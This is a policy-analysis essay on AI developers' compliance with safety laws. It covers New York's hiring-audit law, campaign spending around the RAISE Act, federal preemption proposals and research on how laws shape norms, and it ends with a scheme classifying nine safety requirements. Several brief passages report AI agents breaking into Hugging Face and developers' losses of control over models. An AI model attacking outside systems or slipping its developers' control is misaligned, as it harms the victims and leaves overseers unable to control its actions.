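The law also lacks the informed partners that Acemoglu and Jackson's model depends on. Candidates have the strongest reason to complain, but they rarely know whether software rejected them. They are even less likely to complain if the employer never sends the required notice.

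Few employers had published bias audits before the law, so it did conflict with their practice. If such conflict normally led to open protest, we would expect some employers to have sued. They had less reason to sue because the city had already made the law easier to avoid. After receiving many public comments, it postponed enforcement and narrowed the definition of covered tools. Earlier lobbying may therefore partly explain the low compliance after 2023.

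Even published audits can hide bias. They report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. The city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from many employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that this blurs differences between positions. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one job, then 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each job but 1 when the auditor combines the data, so the tool appears to treat men and women equally.

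### Campaign money and the RAISE Act's sponsor

Some AI investors and executives have tried to influence who makes the rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity.

The group's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it and called for federal legislation.

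Bores then ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million to support him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Over $13 million of the money supporting him came from Public First, a network that Anthropic indirectly funds. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39%.

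The money may not have decided the result. Hochul and the retiring representative supported Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with at least $10 million. Transformer notes that Bores's estimated chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the election. The attacks may even have helped him by attracting national attention.

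The campaign is also poor evidence that the RAISE Act conflicted with developers' norms. By then, the law mostly required what the leading developers were already doing, and two of them had spoken in favour of it. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for his donors and his past work at the data company Palantir. Many of the group's donors are investors the law does not apply to. They may have wanted to discourage other politicians from proposing stricter rules, as the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024 by spending over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown.

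The dispute also divided OpenAI. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. His withdrawal is stronger evidence of staff opinion than an open letter that requires nothing of the company, but it does not show what most employees thought.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Many of them ran in safe seats. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, including Wiener. But candidates do not always support the policies of the groups that back them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

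### Attempts to override state laws

Technology companies and trade associations have promoted preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, as an alternative to fighting each state separately. The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

| Date | Proposal or action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
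| December 11, 2025 | Executive order | A Justice Department task force can sue states, which may also lose some broadband funds |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework | Asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 4, 2026 | Draft House bill | Would override state AI laws for three years |
| July 1, 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Claims that federal rules override state laws that conflict with them |
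| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| November 19, 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Would let stricter state laws stand |

*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) and *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) give details of these measures. None had become a statute by December 1, 2026. Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor might go ahead with the revised version without her Republican co-author.

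Companies have a reasonable argument for a single standard. By the Computer & Communications Industry Association's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The association's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can keep (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

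The argument is weaker for rules on frontier developers, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are so similar that a company that complies with one has already done most of the work needed to comply with the other. The association also estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

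A strict federal law would help show what companies object to. If they dislike only the differences between states, they should accept a strict federal law that replaces the state rules. The Washington Examiner has reported industry resistance to audits in a federal draft, which suggests that companies also object to what the rules require. The revised FRONTIER Act would be a less useful test because it would leave stricter state laws in place, so a company could oppose it either for being strict or for failing to create a single standard.

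xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have added pressure, but Governor Jared Polis had been asking for changes since he signed the original.

### When the same company changes sides

Comparing a company's reactions to different rules can help separate the explanations for resistance. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, supported the RAISE Act in 2025 and asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. This counts against the idea that OpenAI simply dislikes state laws. The later laws were closer to what it already did, as the norm account predicts, but they also cost it less, which could also explain its support.

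OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is more informative because the change would have added a duty, although one that fit the company's newly expanded monitoring. But the attack on Hugging Face had also damaged OpenAI's reputation, which gave the company a reason to support regulation whatever its engineers thought.

Musk supported SB 1047 before xAI had published a safety framework, although the bill would have required the company to change its practices substantially. xAI then sued over AB 2013, which required much less. If practice norms or compliance costs explained these positions, Musk would have opposed SB 1047 and xAI would have accepted AB 2013. Musk has warned about AI risks for years, so he may have approved of strict safety rules while objecting to any disclosure that could help competitors. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter of the EU code fits this explanation.

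In that case, Musk's approval would explain more than xAI's practice does. His earlier public warnings are independent evidence of that approval, but we lack similar evidence for most of the other executives who decided whether their companies would sign, sue or lobby.

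## Can a rule change the norms it conflicts with?

Resistance to a rule may fade if the rule changes what companies and their staff consider normal or right. Researchers struggle to show that laws have this effect, because norms also influence laws. For example, a legislature may ban smoking in offices only after most people have come to dislike the practice.

### Judgements on either side of a legal limit

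Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by studying laws that set a numerical limit. A British shopkeeper may sell alcohol to a customer aged 18 years and one month but not to one aged 17 years and 11 months. The two sales are about equally harmful, so if people judge them very differently, the legal limit is probably the reason. About 7,000 people in the UK, the US and China took part in the experiments.

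The 2021 working paper by Lane and colleagues gives detailed results for the UK and China. Participants read short stories about five kinds of behaviour and rated how socially appropriate each was, from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Each person saw only one version of a story, so nobody directly compared the legal act with the illegal one. Most could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what others approve of instead of their own opinion.

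| Law | Acts compared | Drop in average rating, UK samples |
|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | One month above and below 16 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Alcohol sales | One month above and below 18 | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | €100 below and above the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Drink-driving | 0.079% and 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding | 69 and 71 miles per hour | 0.27 to 0.78 |

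Neighbouring answers on the scale were about 0.67 apart, so crossing the limit moved the average judgement by more than one answer for the first three laws. The driving laws had weaker effects. Participants thought drivers often break these laws by accident and the police find it hard to measure the offence precisely, and those who held these views generally showed smaller drops. By this reasoning, a limit on the computing power used to train a model should affect norms more than a ban on "unreasonable" risk, because a developer can measure its computing power and would rarely exceed a limit by mistake.

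The researchers also tested proposed limits that had no legal force, such as a stricter drink-driving limit that a panel of scientists recommended in one story. In seven of the ten tests, the proposed limit made no significant difference to people's ratings. Only the scientists' drink-driving limit ever had as much effect as the law. A statute may therefore influence norms more than expert guidance does. However, participants also knew the real limit, which may have overshadowed the proposal.

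Among 248 students in China, where the rule of law is weaker, legal limits most strongly affected judgements of undeclared cash and speeding, and had no significant effect on judgements of drink-driving. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) later confirmed the basic finding with about 4,000 people and found little sign that it differed by gender or race.

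These experiments measure only the jump at the limit, not whether a speed limit of 70 changes how people judge driving at 90. The laws were also long established and fairly uncontroversial, so the results provide little evidence about a new rule that most of an industry rejects.

A law can also strengthen the norm it was meant to weaken. After the First World War, several US states banned German from their schools. *Backlash* (Vasiliki Fouka, 2020) compared German Americans who went to school under the bans with those who did not. The affected group was less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War and more likely to marry other German Americans and give their children distinctly German names. The bans threatened a community's identity, whereas an AI company that keeps its training data secret is mostly protecting its profits, so a similar reaction seems more likely among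 engineers who strongly believe in releasing open models than among companies in general.

### Penalties that officials refuse to impose

In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the legal scholar Dan Kahan gives another reason why strict laws can fail to change norms, using American laws on date rape, domestic violence and drunk driving as examples. When legislators set penalties far harsher than officials and jurors thought fair, police made fewer arrests, prosecutors brought fewer charges, juries convicted less often and judges passed lighter sentences. The public could see that offenders went unpunished, which reinforced the norm that legislators had wanted to change.

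Kahan argues that milder penalties can succeed because most officials and jurors feel a duty to apply the law. If a penalty is only slightly harsher than they would choose, this duty outweighs their reluctance. As they enforce the law, more people come to condemn the behaviour, and legislators can then raise the penalty without meeting the same resistance.

Suppose officials think $1 million is a fair fine for skipping a safety test, and will impose up to twice what they think is fair. They would not impose a $10 million fine. But if the legislature starts at $2 million and officials gradually come to see that as fair, the legislature can raise the fine to $4 million, and later, in the same way, to $8 million and then $10 million.

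Kahan's argument applies only where officials and jurors share the offenders' norms. A juror who sometimes drives after drinking may sympathise with a drunk driver, but few jurors have trained a frontier model and so have a similar reason to sympathise with an AI developer. The argument fits AI companies' own staff better. An engineer might report a skipped test if the employer would pay a modest fine, but stay silent if the report could bankrupt the company and put colleagues out of work.

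Mild penalties do not guarantee enforcement either. New York City sets small fines for unaudited hiring tools but rarely looks for violations. Officials have to detect violations before a small penalty can influence anyone's norms.

### What people learn from a penalty

Bénabou and Tirole explain how a penalty can change behaviour by revealing what other people value. In a simplified version of their model, a person does the right thing when

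ve + y + μR > c

where v is how much the person cares about others, e is the benefit to others, y is the penalty avoided and c is the cost of complying. R is the difference in reputation between those who comply and those who do not, and μ is how much people care about reputation.

The reputational incentive to comply, R, depends on how many people comply. The few who refuse look especially selfish when almost everyone complies, and the few who comply earn admiration when almost nobody else does. Under the model's usual assumptions, reputation matters least when both choices are common, so the government needs the strongest penalties then. Few AI developers currently commission full audits, so a company that does so stands out. If half the industry did, a company would get less credit for an audit and face little shame for skipping one, and the spread of audits might stall unless the law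 required them.

A penalty also conveys information if the government knows something that companies do not. A heavy fine could reveal that the harm is serious, which gives people who care about it more reason to comply. But it could also reveal that many others would cheat without the fine, which weakens the norm. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a government should set tougher penalties than it otherwise would to show that the harm is large, and softer ones to show that most people already behave well.

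Two laboratory experiments support parts of this account. In one, by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, pairs of players earned money according to the lower of their two efforts. Penalties for low effort worked when the experimenters imposed them automatically. But when a third party who had watched an earlier round chose to impose them, players who had worked hard concluded that their partner had not, and reduced their own effort.

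In the other experiment, Tyran and Feld introduced a penalty too small to deter selfish behaviour. It had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions to a common fund rose significantly when participants voted for it themselves. The votes led them to expect more cooperation from one another. A rule that AI companies helped choose might therefore change their norms more than an identical rule they opposed.

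The model fits AI less well in one respect. Legislators usually know less than developers about how dangerous an AI system is, so companies would learn little about the danger from the size of a fine. They could still learn from the fine how seriously the public takes that danger.

### Binding promises in an AI race

Companies could also choose a penalty by making promises that become costly to break. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compare this approach with penalties for everyone who takes risks. Their model makes several assumptions:

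- Companies race in pairs, and each develops either safely or unsafely throughout.
- Safe development costs more and takes longer.
- The winner's prize is far larger than any income earned during the race.
- A disaster costs an unsafe company everything it has won.
- Companies tend to copy others that do better.

In the main example, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The table shows what a company can expect to win, ignoring the small amounts earned along the way. A value of 1 means winning the whole prize at the safe speed, and p is the probability of a disaster.

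| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe company | 1.5(1 − p) | 0.75(1 − p) |

Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if 0.5 is greater than 0.75(1 − p), or when p is above about 33%. But a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe chooses safety only if p is above about 78%. Between these values, companies take risks that leave them all worse off.

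Below 33%, unsafe development has the higher expected value and counts as beneficial innovation in the model. If every risk-taker faces an effective penalty, companies become too cautious in this range, a result Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid the problem by penalising only dangerous projects, but it would need to know the risk in advance.

Han and colleagues instead let the two companies promise each other that they will develop safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If one breaks it, the other company or an outside institution slows the offender down. A company that refuses to promise faces no punishment but gains no head start, because rivals that are willing to promise will also take risks against it.

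In calculations for a population of 100 companies, most made and kept promises when the risk was in the lower part of the middle range. When the risk was low, most declined to promise and developed unsafely, and when it was high, most were safe without promising. Some companies made promises and broke them if punishing offenders was too costly. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) shows the same contrast across different speeds and risks, where penalties for broken promises reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range but did not suppress it at low risk.

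The argument about over-regulation depends heavily on who is harmed in a disaster. In the model, only the companies lose, so a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable. If a disaster also did the public ten times as much harm as the prize is worth, then by the same arithmetic safe development would be better whenever the risk exceeded about 3%. The model is therefore more relevant to failed products than to catastrophes.

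Real AI commitments also differ from those in the model. The White House pledges of 2023 carried no penalty, and Anthropic's former promise to pause applied whether or not its rivals made one. California's SB 53 is closer to the model because a developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, but a large developer cannot opt out of having one. In the model, the freedom to opt out lets companies avoid over-regulation. SB 53 compensates for removing that freedom by letting them decide how much to promise.

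### From pledges to audits

American AI policy has moved from voluntary pledges to disclosure requirements, and some legislators now want audits. The 2023 White House pledges and the 2025 state laws on safety frameworks largely matched what the leading developers were already doing. Existing practice explains these steps better than any incident does, since no AI failure comparable to the Hugging Face attack had happened by then.

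Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, also provides for audits, so it followed experts' approval of audits more than a change in what companies do.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 could help audits become normal before a law makes them compulsory. Neither originally required frontier developers to commission an audit. The original SB 813 would have rewarded outside review by giving developers some protection in lawsuits over harm if a state-approved private body certified their AI models. AB 1405 would have made auditors easier to supervise by requiring them to enrol with the state before carrying out audits mandated by other laws.

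The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is more demanding of companies but has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta, Google and xAI signed it, although each had resisted earlier AI rules. They may have accepted it more readily because they could break it without being fined.

The attack on Hugging Face is a likely reason for the change, since companies signed the Accord less than three months later. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to admit outside evaluators that September. But employees and executives had been calling for slower development that summer, so approval norms may have been changing too. The attack could have changed those norms, or only made it harder for companies to refuse. If the norms have changed, companies will probably keep commissioning audits and accepting unwelcome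 results after public attention moves on.

### Whether to tighten gradually

Kahan's argument supports gradual tightening. Acemoglu and Jackson's formal result on small steps does too, but only under narrow conditions. Early rules can also inform later ones. For example, the attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right first step because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

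Critics of gradual tightening worry that passing weak rules reduces political support for strong ones. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with AI and move on. Psychologists have studied the opposite possibility, that people who agree to a small request become more likely to accept a large one. Beaman and colleagues' 1983 meta-analysis of that research found mixed results, some of them the opposite of what was predicted. The experiments also concern individuals, so they are weak evidence about legislatures.

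So far, weak AI rules have not prevented stricter ones in the United States. Disclosure laws followed the White House pledges, and Illinois added an audit requirement. Campaigners might have won more by concentrating on strict rules from the start, but the governor's veto of SB 1047 suggests that California would have passed either a modest law or none.

A weak rule does more damage when it legally blocks stronger ones. The first version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have prevented states from tightening their own rules in response to its failures. Supporters of gradual tightening therefore have good reason to oppose a modest federal law that overrides state rules, even if they would welcome the same law without that provision.

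A more serious objection is that AI may develop too quickly for rules to change norms in time. American tobacco policy took about 30 years to move from health warnings on cigarette packets in 1966 to California's ban on smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995. By contrast, OpenAI first classed a model as a high cybersecurity risk in February 2026, and its agents broke into Hugging Face five months later.

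People draw opposite conclusions from the speed of AI development. The American Enterprise Institute fears that legislators will write detailed rules that soon go out of date, while critics of tightening rules gradually fear that a disaster will come before the next rule. Han and colleagues cite a version of this dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control.

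Norms can change quickly. When the UK introduced its COVID-19 lockdown, the share of survey respondents who believed that most people approved of such measures rose substantially, according to research cited by Bénabou and Tirole. People then travelled less, and the change in perceived norms explained this better than the weakly enforced rules did. But the pandemic itself was visible and frightening, so the law may not have caused the whole change. A similarly rapid change in AI industry norms might require a disaster that the rules were supposed to prevent.

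Gradually tightening a rule is easier to defend where companies can correct their mistakes. A developer can improve a poor safety framework the year after publishing it, but it cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model after releasing them. A rule against such releases would therefore have to be strict from the beginning. It would also need strong public enforcement, since legislators could not wait for the industry's norms to support it.

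For other rules, legislators could pass the whole sequence at once, with audits and higher fines taking effect on fixed dates or when models reach defined capabilities. Companies would have time to adapt, and opponents could not block each step by preventing a new vote. Steps tied to capabilities would also keep pace with AI better than steps tied to fixed dates. But developers usually measure those capabilities themselves, which can lead to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

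## How can a proposed AI safety requirement be classified?

To predict how AI developers will respond to a proposed requirement, an analyst can start with two questions. Do most of the developers it covers already do what it would require? Do most of their staff and most outside experts think they should? The answers sort requirements into four classes, each with a likely industry response and a suitable form of enforcement.

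No published scheme seems to classify AI safety requirements by norm fit. The procedure below combines the theories and studies described earlier, and nobody has tested it.

### The closest published schemes

Dick Ruimschotel and the Dutch Ministry of Justice developed a checklist, the Table of Eleven, to help officials judge whether people would comply with a new law. Six of its factors affect compliance even without inspections, including the costs and benefits of complying, how acceptable people find the rule, and how their neighbours would react to a breach. The other five concern enforcement and include the chance of an inspection and the severity of the penalty. Parker and Nielsen, in *Compliance*, turn the table into 14 questions, which also cover respect for the regulator and whether compliance matters to a company's business model.

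*Explaining Regulatory Non-compliance* (Elffers, van der Heijden and Hezemans, 2003) used the Dutch table to study two laws, on rent subsidies and farm chemicals. The survey used chance to disguise each person's answer, so respondents could admit to a breach without incriminating themselves. The benefits of breaking the rule, social norms and deterrence helped to explain who complied, but knowledge of the rules and general respect for the law did not. The size of each influence differed considerably between the two laws, so an analyst can't apply weights from one law to another. The respondents were also tenants and family farmers, not large companies.

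Vandenbergh (2003), in *Beyond Elegance*, proposes that eight norms, including autonomy, fair process and conformity, influence how corporate managers respond to environmental law. He classifies norms rather than proposed rules, and offers his list as a framework for others to test. He warns that a well-publicised wave of prosecutions could persuade managers that violations are common and so reduce compliance.

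Schemes designed for AI use different criteria. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, compare disclosure, registration, licensing and audits by whether they are feasible and whether they conflict with other goals. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates ways of governing deployed AI models under four scenarios and finds industry self-regulation the weakest of the four. Three of the 20 ratings for that scenario are "Blocks", because those mechanisms need a trusted outsider to verify them. No other scenario has a "Blocks" rating. Neither scheme includes an estimate of how many developers already do what a rule requires.

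### The procedure

1. Split the proposal into single demands, each placing one duty on one group of companies. "Test every model and publish the results" contains two demands, and a company might welcome one and resist the other. The designers of the Dutch table also recommend assessing a single target group and very specific obligations.
2. Estimate practice, the share of the covered developers that already do what the rule demands. Count conduct where there is evidence of it, and record companies as unknown where there is none.
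3. Estimate approval, the share of staff and experts who think developers should do it. Keep staff, experts and executives separate, and note the date of each source.
4. Estimate what a company would lose to its rivals by complying, both if it complied alone and if they all had to.
5. Establish whether staff, peers or outsiders could see a breach, and whether they would have a reason to report it.

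A proposed requirement is classified by what share of developers follow it and what share approve of it. The dividing line is 50%, because a norm is what most members of a group do or approve of. The evidence usually gives a range. If four of ten developers follow a practice, three do not and three are unknown, the share that follows it is between 40% and 70%. Because that range includes 50%, the analyst should report both possible classes instead of choosing the more convenient one.

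A simple formula covers the loss to rivals:

L = C + dm

C is the direct cost of complying, d is the number of days the rule delays a release, and m is the profit lost on each of those days. A company that waits alone has a high m because customers can switch to a rival, but m falls if every rival has to wait too.

Estimates of C need regular updates. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive costs of changing a product. They expect AI to cheaply do much of the administrative work, including running evaluations and compiling reports, and suggest that some rules should take effect only once it can. Automation would do less to reduce the cost of a delay that a rule requires.

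### The four classes

| | Most staff and experts approve | Most do not approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Most developers do it** | Self-policing, so light checks are enough | Symbolic compliance, so audit the substance |
| **Most developers do not do it** | Companies wait for one another, so set one deadline for all and inspect | Open resistance, so use strong public enforcement or build norms first |

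If developers already follow a requirement and approve of it, a company that breaks it stands out, and its staff have a reason to object. A regulator can then check a sample of companies and rely on reports for the rest.

When people approve of a requirement but few companies follow it, the usual obstacle is competition. Each company would comply if its rivals did. A single deadline for all companies removes that obstacle, and inspections reassure them that no rival is gaining by ignoring the requirement.

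A company may also follow a practice that its staff and executives dislike, because customers, courts or officials expect it. The company then has a reason to do only the minimum that will satisfy those outsiders. Auditors therefore need to check whether the company does what its documents describe, not just whether the documents exist.

Developers are most likely to sue, lobby or openly break the rules when they neither practise nor approve of what a requirement demands. A government can enforce such a requirement with frequent inspections and large penalties, or begin with a milder rule and tighten it as norms change. The gradual approach is a poor choice if irreversible harm could occur before norms change.

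The other two estimates can change how a requirement is enforced. If nobody outside the company can see a breach, the requirement needs inspection, even if it is practised and approved. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes self-reporting without outside verification as the only accountability mechanism for developers' voluntary commitments. A practice can also weaken over time if following it means losing a lot of ground to rivals, as may have happened with promises to pause.

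AI developers have some reason to police one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the AI industry, yet competition tempts each company to cut corners and leave its rivals to bear most of the cost. It concludes that developers need a way to police one another or share information. But even developers who want to police one another will struggle if they can't see what happens inside each other's companies.

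### Nine requirements

The table classifies nine requirements as they would apply to five American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (including Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The practice estimates draw mainly on the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, on Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, and on the companies' published documents. The expert figures come from the 2023 survey of 51 people. The confidence level reflects the weaker of the two estimates.

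| Requirement | Practice | Approval | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 5 of 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI have backed laws that require it | Practised and approved | Medium |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 4 or 5 of 5 | About 98% of experts | Practised and approved | Medium |
| Report incidents to the government | Little evidence, and reports are confidential | Anthropic and OpenAI have backed laws that require it | Approved but not practised | Low |
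| Protect whistle-blowers | 4 of 5 have some form of policy, but 3 of them have inconsistent records | No survey, but staff would benefit | Approved but not practised | Low |
| Commission third-party audits | 0 or 1 of 5 | About 98% of experts | Approved but not practised | Medium |
| Secure model weights | 3 of the 4 companies scored had documented some measures by the end of 2024 | Companies want to protect their own property | Practised and approved | Low |
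| Publish a summary of training data | At least 4 of 5 | xAI sued, and several summaries are thin | Practised but not approved | Low |
| Obtain a licence before training | 0 of 5 | Conflicting statements from executives | Neither | Low |
| Pause when a government orders it | No firm commitments | Leaders of three companies, if all rivals stop | Neither, unless the pause binds all rivals | Low |

None of the nine earns high confidence. That would require a recent survey of developers' staff, and none seems to exist.

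Small changes in wording can move a requirement to another class. Most of the five developers test for dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the institute assessed. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. A law that required them would demand something developers do not currently do. A law requiring outside tests before a company uses a model internally would also depart from existing practice, since OpenAI disclosed that its external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

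There is particularly little evidence on incident reporting. Wang and colleagues found that only two of 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had documented sharing safety information with the government by the end of 2024. Both did so through agreements that gave a government institute access to their models, which is different from reporting an accident. California has since required incident reports, but outsiders cannot count them. OpenAI publicly disclosed about a third of its known losses of control, which suggests that voluntary reporting was incomplete, though disclosing incidents to the public is different from reporting them to the government.

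A whistle-blower policy does not guarantee that whistle-blowers are protected. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, while Google DeepMind and Meta have described theirs to the institute or published related material, such as an anonymous hotline. The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most strongly, for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company. Most of the five companies could comply at once with a law that required only a written policy, but a law that required them to protect people from retaliation would demand more.

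Weight security probably belongs among the practised and approved requirements, because a theft harms the developer itself. However, the institute says it can't assess how much companies spend on weight security because they rarely disclose it, and most outsiders would notice a failure only after a theft. A regulator should therefore inspect security directly instead of relying on light checks.

Training-data summaries are classified as they are partly because California already requires them. Before that law, few developers would have counted as practising disclosure. A requirement for a searchable list of every dataset would still conflict with both what developers do and what they approve of.

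The pause is hard to classify because its supporters may not agree on what they support. The Future of Life Institute notes that supporters' proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. An analyst would need to settle these points before asking anyone's opinion of the pause.

### Worked case: third-party audits

Suppose a law requires that, every year and before its next major release, each of the five developers have an independent body examine whether its safeguards work.

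Anthropic comes closest to already complying. Its framework provides for outside checks on whether it has followed its procedures and for external reviews of its risk reports, but one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said it had "no independent audit". The reviewers also found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and no audit body at xAI, and the institute recommended that Meta establish auditing mechanisms. OpenAI uses many external testers, but it pays some of them, and testing one model is narrower than auditing a company's safeguards. The share of these five companies that already comply is therefore 0% on a strict count and 20% if Anthropic's reviews qualify.

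In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents (about 98%) agreed at least somewhat that developers should commission audits. The researchers had invited 92 people. Even if all 41 who did not reply opposed audits, a majority of those invited (54%) would have supported them. Support would have been 99% if all 41 were in favor.

The survey is three years old, so opinions may have changed. But approval among the respondents would fall below half only if at least 25 of the 50 supporters had changed their minds, which seems unlikely, especially since experts still argue for audits. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessments of leading developers. The team came from more than two dozen organisations, none of them a frontier developer, so the proposal adds little evidence about what developers' own staff think.

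To illustrate the loss to rivals with invented figures, suppose an audit costs $5 million and delays a release by 14 days. A company that waits alone loses $10 million a day, which brings its total cost to $145 million. If every developer has to wait, the company's daily loss falls to $2 million and its total cost to $33 million. A common deadline could therefore remove more than three quarters of the cost without making the audit any cheaper.

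Anyone could check whether a developer had published an audit report, but few people could tell whether the audit was thorough. Guha and colleagues warn that auditors may approve companies without real scrutiny if the standards are flexible and the companies pay the auditors. They recommend that the government oversee AI auditors, much as a board oversees the auditors of American public companies.

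The analyst classifies the requirement as approved but not practised, with medium confidence. The law should set one deadline for all five developers, and the regulator should check that the reports exist and inspect the auditors' work. If staff turned out to oppose audits that outside experts support, the analyst should expect more lobbying and fewer reports from inside the companies.

### Worked case: a licence before training

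Suppose instead that the five developers need a federal licence before starting any training run above 10^26 operations, and that each application takes 60 days.

Practice is 0%, because developers currently decide for themselves when to start. Approval is much harder to estimate. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. If those companies employed 20,000 people, the signatories would make up only about 5% of them, and the views of the other 95% would be unknown. The letter also did not ask for licences, so even the signatories may not support them.

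The remaining evidence is statements by executives, which conflict. Sam Altman urged senators to adopt federal licensing in 2023, but told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Guha and colleagues point out that companies that supported licensing might also have benefited from it, since a licence can keep out smaller competitors. Most people in the industry probably do not approve, but this is little more than a guess.

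At the same invented loss of $10 million a day, a company that was the only one to wait 60 days would lose $600 million, plus perhaps $5 million for the application. A federal law would also delay its American rivals but not its foreign ones. If that reduced the daily loss to $4 million, the total would be $245 million.

The deterrence formula gives the penalty needed to outweigh that loss. If inspectors would detect 80% of unlicensed runs, the fine would have to exceed $245 million divided by 0.8, or about $306 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53 would be far too small, but the EU could fine a company with revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, which would be enough. The required fine would be higher if a company that broke the rule could win customers from American rivals that were waiting.

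A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so cloud providers and staff would probably know about it. But Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could evade a threshold by training several smaller models and combining their outputs. They also doubt that a government could quickly create the agency, eligibility criteria and tests that licensing would need.

The analyst classifies the licensing requirement as neither practised nor approved, with low confidence, and should expect lobbying and litigation before any open breach, because these developers can afford both. If 60% of staff supported licensing in a survey, the classification would change to approved but not practised, and a deadline that also covered foreign rivals would matter more than a campaign to change opinions.

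### Checking the classes against past rules

The table applies the classes to six past demands, using the evidence that would have been available before companies responded.

| Demand | Class | Expected response | Actual response | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework | Practised and approved | Ready compliance | Leading developers published frameworks | Yes |
| SB 1047: penalties for causing serious harm | Neither | Open resistance | Several developers lobbied against the bill | Yes |
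| SB 1047: annual audits | Approved but not practised | Acceptance of a common deadline | Developers opposed the bill as a whole | Unclear |
| EU code: copyright chapter | Neither | Refusal to sign | Meta and xAI refused, most leading developers signed | Mostly no |
| AB 2013: summarise training data | Neither | Open resistance | xAI sued, others published thin summaries | Partly |
| Local Law 144: audit hiring tools | Neither | Open resistance | Few employers posted audits | Partly |

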